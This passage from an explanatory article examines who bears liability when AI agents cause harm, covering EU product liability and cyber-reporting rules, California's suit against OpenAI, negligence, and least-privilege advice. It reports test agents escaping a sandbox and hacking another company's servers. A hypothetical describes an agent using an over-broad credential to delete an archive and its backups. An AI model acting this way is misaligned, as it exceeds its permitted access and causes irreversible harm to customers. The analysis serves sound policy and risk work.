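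Even individuals may have to wait for protection. The Directive leaves products placed on the market before the deadline under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products. Courts may have to decide whether replacing an agent's model is such a change. National laws are also late. By August, Covington counted only three countries that had adopted theirs: Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of December 4.

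The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### Duties to report

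The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may make some failures easier to see. Companies had mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security (ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). They must give an early warning within 24 hours and submit the main notification within 72 hours (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Act's full security requirements for products apply from December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

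These duties target attacks. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, such as EchoLeak, would probably not count as actively exploited. If an agent misunderstands its task and deletes a folder, the product's security may be intact, so the manufacturer would probably not have to report that either. Yet most of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' registry involved no attacker. The Act could therefore improve the record of attacks but leave most accidents unrecorded.

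### Lawsuits in California

In the most prominent American case, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped a sandbox and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The article notes that the hacked company pays for the cleanup after such a break-in.

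California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the company a "public nuisance" and accusing it of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order changes, impose civil penalties, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

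Neither suit directly addresses what happens when a business buys an agent that harms the business's customers. Such a case could depend on *negligence*, which generally makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to others. If everyone was careful and the agent still caused harm, a victim who has to prove negligence gets nothing, and so bears the remaining risk. Juries may still hold a careful company liable, however. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls.

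### One deleted archive

Suppose a small company stores documents online for families and local businesses. It buys an agent to maintain its servers. The agent finds a credential that grants too much access and uses it to delete the archive and its backups, much as happened at PocketOS.

One view is that whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should be liable, and that is often the vendor. If a vendor with 10,000 customers builds a check on deletions for €500,000, the check costs €50 per customer. If each customer built its own for €2,000, they would spend €20 million in total. The vendor also learns from failures at every customer, while the first failure a small company sees may be the loss of its own archive.

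But the same reasoning doesn't always put the risk on the maker. The vendor couldn't have known that the credential was in a file. The storage company could have restricted it, or kept a backup elsewhere, at little expense. The hosting firm could have delayed all deletions by two days, which would have protected its customers from human mistakes too.

The other view is that the company that deploys an agent should be liable for what it does, because the company chooses what the agent can access and benefits from its use. This gives the company a reason to limit the agent's permissions, and lets customers claim from a business they know. Holding the company liable is less fair if the vendor's latest update made the agent more likely to take risky actions. The company also never chose to give the agent that credential, although it was careless to leave it where the agent could use it.

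Separating the customer's claim from the question of who finally pays makes the two views easier to reconcile. Customers should be able to claim from the storage company, since they can't be expected to find out which supplier was at fault. The company should then be able to recover a share from the vendor or the host if either could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

The Directive would go some way towards this for the families. If the agent was defective, they could claim from its vendor, and the storage company's carelessness with the credential would not reduce that claim. They might also be able to claim from the storage company if a court treated its service as defective software. If both companies were liable, the families could recover the full amount from either, and that company could then seek a share from the other. The business customers could not claim under the Directive,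 even if their files were on the same disk, and would have to rely on their contracts and other national law.

### When not to use an agent

Liability works only if the responsible party can pay. Suppose the agent saves the storage company €1,500 a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying data worth €2 million to customers. The expected harm is €2,000 a year, more than the saving. But if the company has only €100,000 to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is €100 a year. It gains by using the agent, and its customers bear nearly all the risk.

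Insurance could correct this, because an insurer covering the full €2 million would have to charge about €2,000 a year or more, and at that price the agent would no longer be worth using. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, but it does require the European Commission to report on whether product liability insurance is available. The first report isn't due until December 2030.

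The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider the remaining risk before they build a system. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs." He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. It makes sense to consider whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk of accidents, too.

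An organisation that fails this test may still be able to use an agent with fewer privileges. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could draft a reply for the user to check, but it couldn't make payments or open private files. The storage company could let its agent diagnose faults without giving it access to any credential that can delete the archive. If the agent needs such a credential to do its job, the company should leave the job to its staff unless it can make the deletion reversible.
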